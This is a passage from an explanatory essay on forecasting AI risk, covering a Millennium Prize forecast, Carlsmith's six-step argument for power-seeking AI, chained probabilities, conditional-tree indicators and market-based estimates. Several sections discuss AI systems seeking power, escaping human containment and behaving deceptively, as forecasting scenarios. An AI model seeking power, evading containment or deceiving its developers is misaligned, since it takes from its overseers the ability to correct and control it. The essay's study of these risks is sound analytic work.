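Base rates for extinction have no outcomes to test them against, but a forecast about mathematics from the LEAP panel comes closer to a test. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another, or substantially assist in solving it, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10%, 20% and 60%, and similar estimates from the superforecasters and the public.

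Many forecasters with low estimates cited the record of one solution in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next t years is 1 − e^(−t/25). Counting from September 2025, the chance of a solution by anyone, with or without AI, is 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 almost exactly match this base rate, if AI plays a substantial part in every solution. A quarter of the experts gave 3% or lower for 2027, 10% or lower for 2030 and 30% or lower for 2040. Someone who gave those three percentages and accepted the base rate would expect AI to play a substantial part in a third of solutions by 2027 and two-thirds by 2040.

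The superforecaster Dan Mayland, a co-author of the panel's report, rejected the 25-year class. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, he pointed out that the problems were on average about 100 years old when he made his forecast. Seven problems at that average age make about 700 problem-years, with one solution. With six problems left, the expected rate is 6/700 solutions a year, and the chances fall to 2%, 4% and 12%.

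Mayland's reference class is the more biased of the two. CMI chose the problems in 2000 because nobody had solved them, so the years before that could not have included a solution, however easy such problems are in general. Mayland did not rely on the class much. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half.

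Forecasters with high estimates often cited the same statement and AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those with low estimates answered that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. One cited the president of CMI, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about the prize problems.

### Two solutions in three months

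On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, largely on their own, and that OpenAI verified the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

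It is less clear whether the panel's question has resolved. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* requires credible reports by CMI that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. Help counts as substantial if a majority of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and probably could not have been produced without AI. If CMI has issued no credible report by the deadline, the question resolves to no.

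Many forecasters assumed that the prize rules applied, although the criteria don't mention awarding the prize. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute can consider a solution only if it has appeared in an approved outlet, two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept it. Under that assumption, a solution had to appear by the end of 2025 to count for 2027. Mayland therefore gave 2027 a probability of 2%, and was pleased to have found a detail that let him go so low.

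CMI commented without waiting two years. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, records that on 11 September CMI called the Navier–Stokes problem "apparently" settled, but still listed it as active and awarded no prize. The Forecasting Research Institute has to decide whether "apparently" is enough, though CMI has until the end of 2027 to call the problem settled without that qualification. The condition about AI's contribution should be easier to meet. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes the work as a joint product of mathematicians and AI models. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had made significant progress on the same problem, but they had also used AI.

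The table gives average Brier scores over the three deadlines on both readings, assuming that the forecasts for 2030 and 2040 resolve as yes either way. A forecast of 50% for every deadline would score 0.25.

| Forecast | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 | Score if CMI's word is enough | Score if the prize rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution in 25 years | 9% | 19% | 46% | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| One in 700 problem-years | 2% | 4% | 12% | 0.89 | 0.57 |
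| Laplace's rule, one success in 25 years | 14% | 30% | 60% | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Lower quartile of experts | 3% | 10% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Upper quartile of experts | 20% | 50% | 81% | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Laplace's rule uses no information about AI but scores better than the median expert on both readings. It does so only because it assumes a higher rate than the record shows, which happened to help here. The median expert also scores worse than a constant forecast of 50% on both readings, and the difference between the readings is about as large as the difference between the median and the upper quartile. An auditor also can't assume that a low forecast reflects a low opinion of AI. Mayland's 2%, for example, reflects his view of CMI's timetable.

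Other forecasting questions on the subject had stricter or looser conditions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance before 2030. For Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which accepts a solution by anyone, 182 forecasters gave 58%. Some of that gap may be because the two groups last updated their forecasts at different times.

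### What the surprise shows

The panel's first three surveys contained 18 questions. If each question had carried an independent 10% chance of a surprise, the chance of at least one surprise would have been 85%, so a single surprise is weak evidence about the panel's calibration. The three scores above also don't count as three separate errors, because one early solution determines the outcome for all three deadlines.

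The outcome is more informative about the base rate. At one solution every 25 years, the chance of two or more in the 15 months after the survey is about 1 in 800. The two solutions are not independent, since both came from the rapid improvement of AI models, but the constant rate left out that improvement. It described how often human mathematicians solved such problems, and by late 2026 AI models were solving them. The forecasters who argued that AI would change how quickly such problems were solved were right on this point. Even Hassabis's forecast was nearly right about the date, and later press reports suggested that he had meant Navier–Stokes, though a different company solved it.

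This weakens the sceptics' argument from the historical record, which comes from a world without capable AI. But the surprise doesn't provide a better base rate for extinction. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check a proof and little is lost when an attempt fails. Someone who had expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in 2026 could still think it very unlikely to kill everyone, or to cure most diseases, because attempts at either would be slow and limited by physical constraints.

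### Carlsmith's six steps

When no reference class seems close enough, a forecaster can divide the event into parts that are easier to judge. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks. Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen by 2070 for such systems to cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power. He then estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

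In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 prize competition, the health economist Bates put a similar list to 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. Fourteen of them called themselves experts to at least some degree. The essay assumes that AGI already exists, sets no deadline, and separates loss of control from deliberate misuse.

| Step | Carlsmith | All 42 respondents | The 14 experts |
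|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | assumed | assumed |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones | 40% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately orders a catastrophe | not a step | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| Systems in use get the chance to do great damage, and in Carlsmith's version seek power and do it | 65% | 85.1% | 85.9% |
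| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 5.1% | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10%. Bates could not find out which of the six numbers had changed, so readers can trace the original estimate step by step but not the new one.

The list is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. Bates's experts and the full group gave similar answers on every step except whether humanity could stop a misbehaving system. Based on his table, that step explains a little over half of the gap between their totals, though he concludes that it explains almost all of it. If the full group had given the experts' 75.9% for that step, its total would have risen from 18.7% to 24.9%, compared with the experts' 29.6%.

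People who worked through Carlsmith's steps still reached very different estimates. Ten reviewers of his report assigned their own probabilities to the steps, and their overall estimates ran from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares, a ratio of almost four million to one. In 2023 Good Judgment had 21 superforecasters go through the same premises, and their median probability of a catastrophe by 2070 was about 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's original figure.

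### Whether long chains push estimates down

In August 2015 Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction by AI, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People dislike giving probabilities near 100%, and six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%. They also forget to estimate each step's probability as if all the earlier steps had happened.

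A small example shows how much the second error matters. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. In a dangerous world, each of four steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and in a safe world each has a 10% chance. Someone who judges the steps separately will give each a 50% chance and multiply them to get 6%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably dangerous, so the chance of the second step rises to 82%. If each step in turn happens, the chance of the third is 89% and the chance of the fourth is 90%. The correct probability that all four happen is therefore 33%, more than five times as high.

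A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's covers only AI systems that seek power, and a catastrophe could still happen if one of his premises were false. Soares and others prefer to reverse the argument and ask what has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival has six requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of disaster is 74%. Someone who assigns 80% to each of six steps therefore gets a 26% chance of disaster if the chain describes disaster, but 74% if it describes survival.

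Defenders of chains reply that direct guesses have errors too. A vivid story can seem more likely than it is, and listing the steps it requires is a good way to notice this. They can also say that the way to fix careless conditional probabilities is to state them carefully, which requires writing down the steps first. Carlsmith was aware of the danger of careless conditional probabilities when he chose his numbers.

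Bates's survey allows a rough test, because he also asked respondents for the total probability directly. The full group's direct estimate was 23.2%, while the product of their steps was 18.7%. For the experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplying the steps therefore gave an answer about a fifth lower in one group and a quarter lower in the other. Yudkowsky predicts a gap in this direction, but it is tiny compared with the differences between Carlsmith's reviewers. It may also understate the effect, since the same people gave both answers in one sitting and could have kept them consistent. An auditor could ask one random group for the steps to catastrophe, another for the steps to survival and a third for the total alone.

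### Distributions instead of single numbers

Multiplying six averages hides how uncertain each one is. Bates borrowed a remedy from a 2018 paper on alien life by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. For each step he picked one respondent's answer at random, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. He pooled the results using the geometric mean of the odds, which is very sensitive to tiny probabilities, and got 1.6%.

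Two steps and two respondents are enough to see what happened. Suppose Ann gives each step 90% and Ben gives each step 10%. Drawing an answer at random for each step produces

- 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, a quarter of the time;
- 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, half of the time;
- 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, a quarter of the time.

The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the product of the average answers for the two steps (50% × 50%). If the draws are independent, the mean equals the product of the averages for any number of steps, so uncertainty about the steps does not change it. Uncertainty does spread the results out, leaving most of them below the mean and a few far above it.

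Bates is therefore entitled to say that, on his respondents' answers, the risk is more likely than not to be under 3%. He is on weaker ground when he calls 1.6% the best estimate. Someone who thinks each simulated result equally likely to be the true risk should use their mean, which was about 9.6%. (The 18.7% in the table is higher still because Bates averaged the odds at each step before multiplying.)

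Drawing the answers for each step independently is doubtful. Ann is worried about both steps and Ben about neither, so the 9% reflects a mixture of views that neither of them holds. If each person's answers stay together, the only results are 81% and 1%, and the mean rises to 41%. When Bates kept his respondents' answers together, the mean rose to 17.3% and the geometric mean to about 2.3%. The choice between these averages now matters far more than the correlation, and it depends on what the number is for.

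The distribution is most useful for deciding what to study. If the risk is probably either small or very large, learning which it is helps more than refining the average. Bates's simulations suggest that the most informative step to investigate is whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power. That conclusion could hold even if the 1.6% figure is wrong, but it relies on 42 volunteers and one list of steps.

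### Risk models for particular harms

Engineers have multiplied chains of probabilities for decades. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor accident into component failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. The method suits a reactor because engineers can list most of the ways it can fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and examines what it would take to do the same for AI. It concentrates on misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control.

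One approach is to model each scenario separately. Analysts estimate how many attacks happen in a year, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does, and then estimate how AI changes each number. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected annual loss is $50 million. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the loss becomes $160 million. In practice, the analysts use ranges instead of single numbers and run simulations much like Bates's. They link the success rate to AI systems' scores on hacking tests, so that they can update the estimate when a new AI system comes out.

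The other approach is a Bayesian network, a causal diagram that gives each event a probability for every combination of its causes. Such a network can represent the dependence in the example of dangerous and safe worlds, but it can require many estimates. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Ordinary networks also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders changing tactics in response to each other.

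Most current models avoid this work by treating their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Five parameters form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45, so a larger model may only add more guesses. The workshop participants doubted that the data now available justified extra detail.

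They also thought that many of these models effectively give a lower bound, because analysts can cover only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but it can't show that an AI system is safe. Nobody can check the results against records of past events, as insurers do with flood models. Analysts can only test whether the answer changes a lot when an uncertain input changes, and validate parts of the model separately.

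Some analysts fill gaps in their data by asking language models to answer as experts. This is inexpensive, and some studies have found that the models' estimates correlate highly with those of human experts. But it also means using AI to estimate the danger of AI, and a model's estimate may only repeat its training data. If that data includes published values of P(doom), agreement with human experts would not be an independent check on the model's estimate.

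Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Agreement between them would be some reason for confidence, unless they share the same mistake, and disagreement would show which assumptions matter most. Two models may differ tenfold on the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks and still rank three precautions in the same order, which may be enough for setting priorities.

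## Conditional trees: finding earlier events that would change the estimate

Carlsmith's list describes one route to catastrophe, in which every step has to happen. Forecasters who build a conditional tree start from the same kind of distant outcome, but they look for earlier events that would change their estimate of its probability. These events can be anything reasonably likely, whether or not they are steps towards the catastrophe, as long as people can tell whether they have happened.

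### How to build a tree

To build a conditional tree, organisers start with a long-range question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They ask experts to name earlier events, called indicators, that would change their estimate. Forecasters then estimate how likely each indicator is, and how likely extinction would be if it did or did not happen. The organisers arrange the most informative indicators in a tree. Each branch is one combination of indicators occurring or not, ending in a revised probability of extinction. The LEAP panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress are much like a tree with a single indicator.

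Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 3% chance and an indicator a 10% chance. Their estimate of extinction would rise to 12% if the indicator happened and fall to 2% if it didn't. These numbers are coherent because the two later estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, average to the original 3%: 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3. The forecaster could have left out the 2%, since it follows from the other numbers: (3 − 0.1 × 12) / 0.9 = 2.

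### How much an indicator would tell people

The simplest measure of an indicator is the expected size of the change in one person's belief. In the example, there is a 10% chance of a nine-point rise and a 90% chance of a one-point fall, so the expected size is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 percentage points.

Percentage points treat a move from 3% to 12% like a move from 50% to 59%, although the first quadruples the risk. Mutual information avoids this by measuring how much uncertainty the indicator is expected to remove. The uncertainty in a probability p, called its entropy, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). It is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For the example:

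- at 3%, before anything is known, it is 0.194 bits;
- at 12%, if the indicator happens, it is 0.529 bits;
- at 2%, if the indicator doesn't happen, it is 0.141 bits.

The expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.1 × 0.529 + 0.9 × 0.141, or 0.180 bits. Learning the answer therefore removes an average of 0.014 bits, about 7.3% of the original uncertainty. Bad news would leave the forecaster less certain, because 12% is closer to 50% than 3% is. For coherent forecasts, mutual information also equals the improvement in logarithmic score that the forecaster can expect from learning the answer.

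A third measure is how much an indicator is expected to narrow the gap between two people's estimates. Suppose the forecaster at 3% has a colleague at 20%, who gives the same indicator a 50% chance and would move to 22% if it happened and 18% if it didn't. Their gap is now 17 points, and it would shrink to 10 if the indicator happened and 16 if it didn't. Because they disagree about how likely the indicator is, we can use the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise, which gives a probability of 25%. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 16, or 14.5 points, a reduction of about 15%.

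If the two had agreed on how likely the indicator was, the average gap between their later estimates could not have been smaller than the present gap, because each person's present estimate equals the average of their possible later ones. Organisers who want to bring two camps together should therefore look for events whose likelihood the camps dispute.

### The case study

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method between May 2022 and October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction through AI by 2100, then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would raise it a lot. They could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to one of the most valuable questions. Thirteen of the experts put the probability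 of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so the questions mostly reflect what people worried about AI would watch for.

A team of question writers turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions. For example, one interviewee had imagined AI depriving large numbers of people of control over their own lives. The answer to the resulting question is yes if any of five things happens by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election.

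Eight sceptical superforecasters from the adversarial collaboration spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions. The researchers kept 11, added two popular ones from Metaculus, and asked the same eight to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each rated three or six of these 13, chosen at random. The superforecasters later rated ten more questions, two from the interviews and eight from forecasting platforms.

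In the table, the multiplier is the average factor by which respondents would multiply their estimated probability of extinction if the event happened. The other columns give the average share of their uncertainty that learning whether the event happened would remove.

| Indicator and deadline | Superforecasters: multiplier | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Experts: multiplier | Experts: uncertainty removed |
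|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is inadequate, 2050 | 23 | 6.3% | not asked | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, 2030 | 13 | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years, 2030 | 2.5 | 1.7% | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an AI system that sought power, 2050 | 2.4 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
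| Experts think cheap extinction-level pathogens will be feasible, 2030 | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| Heavy spending on AI, alignment looks hard, politicians pay little attention, 2070 | 1.3 | 0.5% | 4.2 | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists, 2070 | 0.8 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 14.7% |

Both groups found signs of concrete harm informative, but the experts gave far more weight to alignment than the superforecasters did. The absence of an aligned AGI by 2070 would move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. The superforecasters may have taken it to mean that nobody had built AGI at all, which would be reassuring. An expert who expects AGI well before 2070 would take it to mean that the AGI in use was unsafe. When people interpret a question differently, its answer can't do much to resolve their disagreement, even if each of them finds it informative.

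The experts expected the answer to a question resolving by 2030 to remove an average of only 0.63% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 5.9% for a later question. The difference is statistically significant despite the small sample. So they did not expect any one near-term answer to change their estimates much, which limits how soon anyone can use such questions to check those estimates.

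### What the trees show

Seven superforecasters also gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four top indicators: the lockouts, the pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking system. Their average estimate of extinction in this exercise was 0.94%. They gave a 2.82% chance that both the pathogens and the million deaths would come true, and in that case their estimate of extinction rose to 6.21%. That combination accounts for almost a fifth of their total extinction risk (0.0282 × 6.21 = 0.175 percentage points out of 0.94).

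If all four indicators came true, the more sceptical superforecasters would multiply their estimate by 10.7, raising it to about 10%. The experts, who started from an average of 17%, would lower theirs to about 10% too if 2050 passed without any developer having shut down a power-seeking system.

The 0.94% is well above the 0.25% that nearly the same people had averaged in July 2023. Between then and the spring of 2024, one superforecaster went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five did not change their estimates. Those two changes raise the seven-person average by half a percentage point, to 0.8% at most. The rest of the increase probably comes from how the researchers combined the answers. They averaged the probabilities of the 16 combinations separately from the chances of extinction in each combination, then multiplied the averages, which generally gives a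 different result from multiplying each person's numbers first and then averaging.

### Better than popular questions, with a head start

McCaslin and colleagues compared the interview questions with ten popular questions about AI from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts with play money. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two of the popular questions, on whether AI could make a full-length film and whether a language model could beat a top chess player, removed practically no uncertainty about extinction.

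However, the interview questions had an advantage. Most of those in the comparison had already scored well in a quick screening of all 75, in which the same superforecasters gave many of the ratings, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. The researchers drew one interview question, on AI systems buying goods by themselves, at random from the bottom half. It removed only 0.02% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, less than most of the platform questions did. The result is good evidence that interviews followed by screening find better questions than popularity does, but we can infer little from it about the average idea from an interview.

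The interviews were also expensive, and language models may be able to do part of the work. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a very small test at a 2023 forecasting conference, where participants judged indicators without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated those from a specially trained GPT-3.5, now an old model, as more informative than those written by other participants.

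### How far one answer can move the ranking

The lockout question ranked first among the 2030 indicators because of one superforecaster, who gave a lockout a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The question removed 25% of that person's uncertainty, but an average of only about 0.5% for the other seven. Their average multiplier was about 1, so the 13 in the table matches nobody's view. McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population.

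That is reasonable, but the answer is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. If the same person had given the lockouts a 0.9% chance instead of 0.5%, the share of uncertainty removed would have doubled to 50%. Few people can reliably tell 0.5% from 0.9%. The superforecasters often struggled at first to give coherent conditional probabilities, and the survey had to prompt them to revise answers in which a single branch contained more risk than their total.

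The same people answered most of the quick screening questions again two months later, which allows a check on stability. For the 2030 indicators, the correlation between the two sets of informativeness scores was 0.03. Every superforecaster rated the deep-learning revenue question as worthless in the screening, but it ranked second in the later round. Some of this instability is due to the change from one minute of thought to 20, and the wording of a few questions also changed. For the later indicators, the correlation was 0.99, but this seems to depend on one person's extreme rating of the million-deaths question, since most individual questions had correlations between 0.1 and 0.4.

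Incoherent answers can also make a useless indicator look informative. *The promise of conditional forecasting* recommends leaving inconsistencies in, on the ground that someone who changes their mind while thinking about an indicator has learned something from it. Suppose a person starts with an estimate of 10% and, after some thought, gives 13% whether or not the indicator happens. The indicator is irrelevant, but under the formula it appears to remove 1.4% of the uncertainty, as much as some of the top entries in the table. The thinking was useful, and an auditor should record it separately from the indicator's value.

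After the study, the institute put the extinction question and four indicators on both platforms. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* has attracted very little trading. Its prices imply a 45% chance of extinction if developers shut down a power-seeking system by 2050 and 13% if they don't, and a 13% chance if deep-learning revenue keeps doubling and 5% if it doesn't. The overall probability must lie between the two figures in each pair, so the prices are coherent only if it is 13% and the shutdown is certain not to happen. But on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, 12 forecasters gave that shutdown a 70% chance.

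### Evidence without cause

If developers shut down an expensive AI system because it was seeking power, the shutdown would be evidence that such systems are dangerous, but it would presumably make people safer. A company could prevent this indicator from coming true by leaving its power-seeking systems running. McCaslin and colleagues did not require indicators to be causes, so a tree can help people notice danger without showing them how to reduce it.

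Some events are evidence of danger but also prompt people to reduce it, so it is unclear whether they should raise or lower the estimate. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that experts thought extinction more likely after a "warning shot" such as the lockouts, because a scare might also push governments and companies to take the risk seriously. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that lockouts might provoke a weaker reaction than deaths or be harder to recover from. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants had said that a series of warning shots that killed many people would lower their estimates, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

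The wording may have contributed. The interviewee who proposed the lockouts had specified that society's response would be insufficient, but the final question left this out, so respondents had to guess how society would respond. The question about a million deaths does include an insufficient response. On Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 22 forecasters gave a 69% chance that the response to such a disaster would be insufficient. Someone who disagrees with that forecast could accept every other number in the tree and still update in the opposite direction.

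### Whether people update as they said they would

If a forecaster says in a tree that an event would raise their estimate from 3% to 12%, their estimate should be about 12% when the event happens, if nothing else has changed. Two theoretical papers give reasons to expect otherwise. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020) models people who overlook some of what a supposed event implies, and proves that, in this model, learning that the event has happened always improves their reasoning about it. In *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026), people work out fewer of the consequences of a supposition than of a known fact. A forecaster who only imagines the lockouts may not consider how voters, courts and AI companies would react, but would have to if the lockouts were in the news.

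People can also change their estimates just by thinking. The two superforecasters who roughly quadrupled theirs may have been responding to events, or to the exercise of working through 16 scenarios. Changes that large would hide most of the updates in the table.

The case study can't yet provide a test. Its earliest indicator is due in 2026 and requires two of three developments, such as reasonably prominent journals publishing at least three review articles written entirely by AI. Forecasters didn't study that question at length. None of the top indicators has a deadline before 2030, when McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again.

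Some indicators could come true sooner, perhaps too easily. The interviewee behind an indicator on deception had in mind an AI system that did something bad after its release, followed by an investigation that ruled out a mistake. As written, the question also resolves as "yes" if a leading company reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, and the wording doesn't exclude laboratory tests designed to provoke deception. If the question resolved that way, forecasters who had imagined the more serious event would have good reason not to update as promised.

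In another study, an event that would raise experts' estimate of risk has already happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

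By their own figures, the experts should then have raised their estimates about fivefold. According to an article republished by Wish Pittsburgh, the institute planned to survey them again to see whether they had. In a study that began after August 2025, 30 superforecasters and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology answered a similar question. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' figure before the indicator came true. This gives no sign of a fivefold rise, but the comparison is loose because the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, and the respondents may not have known about o3's result.

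*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the later study, which is the closest thing to a direct test. Active Site, a non-profit, was running a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work, and forecasters said beforehand how different results would change their estimates of the risk. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with access to language models to complete three core tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

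Forecasters had associated higher success rates with greater risk, so a result this far below expectations should have lowered most of their estimates. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing it, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell, as expected, from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is consistent with their hypothetical answers, in which the median was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded and only 1.3% if half did.

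But these are group medians, so they don't show whether the 30 people whose estimates didn't change had updated as they said they would. Anyone who had said a low result would halve their estimate had not, unlike those who had said the trial was irrelevant. Parry and colleagues could settle this by publishing each person's predicted and actual estimates. They also found that the forecasts of risk were closer together in the second survey, but the forecasters had by then seen one another's answers as well as the trial result, so it isn't clear which caused this.

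## Testing and rewarding answers that may never be settled

Forecasters who don't expect anyone to score their probability of extinction have little reason to work hard on it, or even to report it honestly. Since there is no outcome to score against, economists and psychologists have proposed paying forecasters for predicting one another's answers, inferring the probability from market prices, or only checking whether a person's answers are consistent with one another.

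### Bets that pay before the end

A ticket that pays out if humanity goes extinct should trade close to zero whatever people believe, because no winner could collect. Winners of bets on other questions about 2100 could collect, but they would have to wait too long. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that doubling one's money over eighty years is a bad investment, because it returns only 0.9% a year. It suggests a chain of five-year markets instead, in which traders in 2095 would bet on the actual result, traders in 2090 on the price in the 2095 market, and so on back to the present.

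A chain like this might work for the post's own example, whether the American economy will be larger than China's in 2100. It fails for extinction because traders in 2095 won't buy a ticket that pays out only when they are dead. Traders in 2090 should therefore predict a price of zero, and so should everyone before them.

People who expect doom can instead be paid now and repay the money only if the world survives. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This amounts to a loan at 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky expects never to repay. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the deal made financial sense only if he thought AI had more than about a 35% chance of ending the world by 2030. The method can't measure small probabilities.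 Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 3% chance should accept only about 0.04 percentage points of extra interest a year, and a lender's doubts about being repaid would affect the interest rate far more.

### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that the bond market already makes this kind of bet on an enormous scale. People save in order to have more later. They have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill them, and also if they expect AI to make them so rich that an extra pound hardly matters. In both cases they should save less and borrow more, which pushes up the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). A standard formula in economics combines the two effects:

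r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 1.5% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2.5%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. Long-term real rates were far below that in early 2023, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, in the next 30 years or so.

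Their argument is strong against the view that investors are confident of either outcome, but bond prices are a poor guide to smaller probabilities. If investors think there is a chance q that extinction or abundance will make a bond's payment worthless to them within 30 years, they should pay a fraction q less for a 30-year bond. This adds −ln(1 − q) / 30 to its yearly yield, which is 0.1 percentage points for a 3% chance, 0.35 for a 10% chance and 2.3 for a 50% chance. Government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks can all move long-term rates by more than 0.35 points, so rates might look much the same whether investors gave extinction a 10% chance or none.

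The effect of abundance on interest rates is also disputed. If AI makes capital much more valuable than labour, workers who expect to lose their wages have a reason to save more now, which would lower rates. A rise in rates wouldn't show whether investors expected a boom or a disaster. And a minority who foresee a disaster can't easily correct interest rates, because few people can borrow for 30 years at close to the government's rate. Apart from being able to spend the money early, those who do borrow profit only if other investors come to share their view before the disaster.

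### Paying forecasters to predict one another

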